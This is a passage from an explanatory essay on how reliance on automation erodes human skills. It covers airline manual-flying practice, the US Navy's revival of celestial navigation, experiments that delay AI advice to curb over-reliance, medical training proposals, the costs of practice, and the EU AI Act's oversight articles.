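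Researchers could run a better test by comparing pilots at airlines with different automation policies, ideally before and after one of the airlines changed its policy. According to EASA, some European airlines require full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain height.

Advice alone may not change much. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of training managers and chief pilots at just over 20 airlines. Respondents said that many airlines discourage or even forbid manual practice on ordinary flights, and that pilots fear the airline's flight data will show them exceeding limits. EASA wants airlines to use the same data to weigh the benefits of manual flying against its drawbacks, but this monitoring may itself discourage pilots from flying manually. The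 survey was small and probably attracted the keener airlines. Every European respondent reported practice on ordinary flights, which is hard to reconcile with EASA's account.

### Navigating by the stars

The US Navy has revived celestial navigation, a skill that its machines had replaced. A navigator uses a sextant to measure the angles of the sun, moon, planets and stars, and works out the ship's position from them. GPS made this seem unnecessary. According to the U.S. Navy, its officer training programme at universities stopped teaching the method in 2000 and the Naval Academy stopped in 2006, although the Los Angeles Times (2015) dates the Academy's decision to the late 1990s.

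The U.S. Naval Academy began teaching celestial navigation again in the summer of 2015 because the Navy feared cyberattacks. Officers training as ship navigators had been learning it again since 2011, according to Yachting's *U.S. Navy celestial navigation*.

The Academy's revival of celestial navigation was modest. HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars* reports that students got three hours of lectures and exercises, enough to cover the theory. One person quoted in the article thought that learning to use a sextant at sea could take a year. Even a skilled navigator with a sextant may be off by several miles, whereas GPS is accurate to within yards.

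The crew of the assault ship USS Essex later used the method on a voyage of more than 1,800 nautical miles from Hawaii to the San Diego area, spending six days without GPS or electronic navigation (Surface Warfare Magazine, 2023). This is better evidence than any classroom exercise that the fallback can work. But an error of several miles does little harm in the open Pacific, and the crew had on board a supervisor from the Navy's course for navigators. The method would be much harder to use on a ship that unexpectedly lost GPS near a coast and had no such expert.

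The Navy still trains navigators to work without GPS. In the summer of 2026, the U.S. Department of War described navigators learning to combine radar with paper charts, because ships routinely sail where an enemy could block GPS or send false signals. The Navy gives future officers a short introduction and trains its navigators separately, which costs much less than making everyone proficient.

### Thinking before the machine answers

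Software designers can keep the machine but change when it gives its answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Most received advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some saw the advice immediately, with an explanation. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the advice or click to ask for it.

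People who used these slower designs followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice and explanation right away. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The slower designs also helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than people who don't, so the people who most need the help may get less of it.

When people follow wrong advice less often, oversight improves, but their own skill may not. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) measured learning, again using decisions about food. People who chose first and then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation made better decisions but showed no measurable learning. People did learn when they received only an explanation and had to work out the choice themselves. Delaying the answer may therefore be enough to make people check it, but to learn, they need to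 do some of the reasoning themselves.

Delaying help worked better in a trial with a language model. Harsh Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Math Education with Large Language Models*, gave about 1,200 people practice problems and then tested them on new ones. People learned more from explanations written by the model than from correct answers alone, and those who had to attempt each problem first gained the most. Delay may have helped here because these people were studying mathematics, whereas the people choosing ingredients only had to finish the task. The guided tutor in the Turkish schools had produced no such gain over a textbook.

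These experiments were short, and none of them followed experts at work. The time lost is easier to estimate. If software made a radiologist wait half a minute before showing its result, and she read 100 scans a day, she would lose 50 minutes a day unless she used the wait to read the scans herself. The designers want her to do that, but her employer may have bought the software to save those minutes. A company that sells such software also has a reason to leave out the delay, since its customers will probably prefer the faster product.

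### Teaching and testing people unaided

Most remedies for skill loss in medicine are still only proposals. Tsim and colleagues suggest sorting each task by what the trainee already knows and what AI can do. AI could do a task that is beyond the trainee and does not depend on her judgement. It could support her on a task where she still does the reasoning, or extend what she can do in an area she has mastered. She would do other tasks without AI, working with an experienced colleague, because they require human judgement or because doctors learn by doing them.

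They argue that existing policies are too broad, because a medical school sets rules for a whole year group while each trainee decides from moment to moment whether to open an AI tool. They cite a survey in which 85.5% of graduate medical trainees used AI tools, but 97.1% reported no formal teaching about AI.

But a trainee who sorts her own tasks has to know what she can do, and Tsim and colleagues also cite a study in which at least 95% of 157 first-year medical students overestimated their performance. An experienced doctor would probably have to do the sorting at first, which would take up time the AI was supposed to save. Tsim and colleagues say their scheme makes testable predictions, but so far they have only proposed it.

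Research on calculators gives some support to the simpler rule of teaching people to do a task unaided before letting them use the machine. But AccComp's experience suggests that experts would also need regular tests.

Aviation has the most experience with such tests. The FAA recommends evaluating pilots' manual flying regularly, but warns that familiar exercises may not reveal how skilled a pilot is. It suggests adding less predictable ones, such as flying a visual approach by hand from 20 miles out without the usual aids. Ebbatson's results support this warning, since some of the pilots he tested flew poorly just after their annual licence check.

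Hospitals could similarly track what doctors find on days without AI, but this would harm some patients. If AI raised a doctor's detection rate from 28% to 34%, switching it off for 100 patients would leave about six with a growth that she would otherwise have found. Testing doctors on recorded examinations would avoid this harm, though it would not measure how thoroughly they search. Tests can identify who needs more practice but do not restore lost skill, and no trial seems to have shown that regular unaided tests keep AI users competent.

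In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) propose training judgement and character instead of detailed technical understanding. They write mainly about soldiers, who may have to use a system whose workings nobody can explain. A targeting system might correctly identify an enemy fighter but miss a moral reason not to shoot that they think an experienced person could see. Their argument is plausible, but they report no trial. They also say that many of the qualities they want to train cannot be quantified, which would make it hard to tell whether the training had worked. An army could at least check whether trained soldiers stopped more bad decisions in exercises.

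### Who pays for practice

Keeping staff in practice slows an employer's work every year and occasionally leads to mistakes, while much of the benefit goes to others. A trained pilot or law associate can leave for a rival firm. If a pilot saves a flight, her passengers gain far more than the airline does. A hospital that keeps its doctors in practice may help the patients of a neighbouring hospital whose system has failed. A competitor that gives its staff no practice can also charge less.

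The employer does get some of the benefit. A firm whose staff could work through a long outage would keep its customers and might win some from its rivals. But it would first have to survive years of higher costs, and its managers would have to predict an outage that may never happen.

The Navy does not have this problem because it pays for its own training, would suffer the loss if its ships could not navigate, and does not compete for customers on price. Commercial firms are more likely to pay for practice if a rule makes their competitors pay too, as the FAA's training rule does for American airlines.

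### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general rule, but it deals with oversight rather than practice. Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to choose among job applicants. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret and override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

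These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, 2 August 2028.

The 2010 review of complacency and bias found that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, so making people aware of it is a weak defence. A design that makes people commit to their own answer before seeing the machine's would probably do more than a warning, but Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require such a design.

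Neither article requires overseers to practise the work or take a test without the machine. Nor does either require an organisation to keep anyone who could do the work after the machine is stopped. A strict regulator might read "necessary competence" as something that overseers have to maintain. A looser reading would let an employer appoint someone who was good at the job ten years ago and has only watched the machine since. An ordinary coding assistant is not a high-risk system, so these articles don't require a software firm to make sure its programmers can still work without one.
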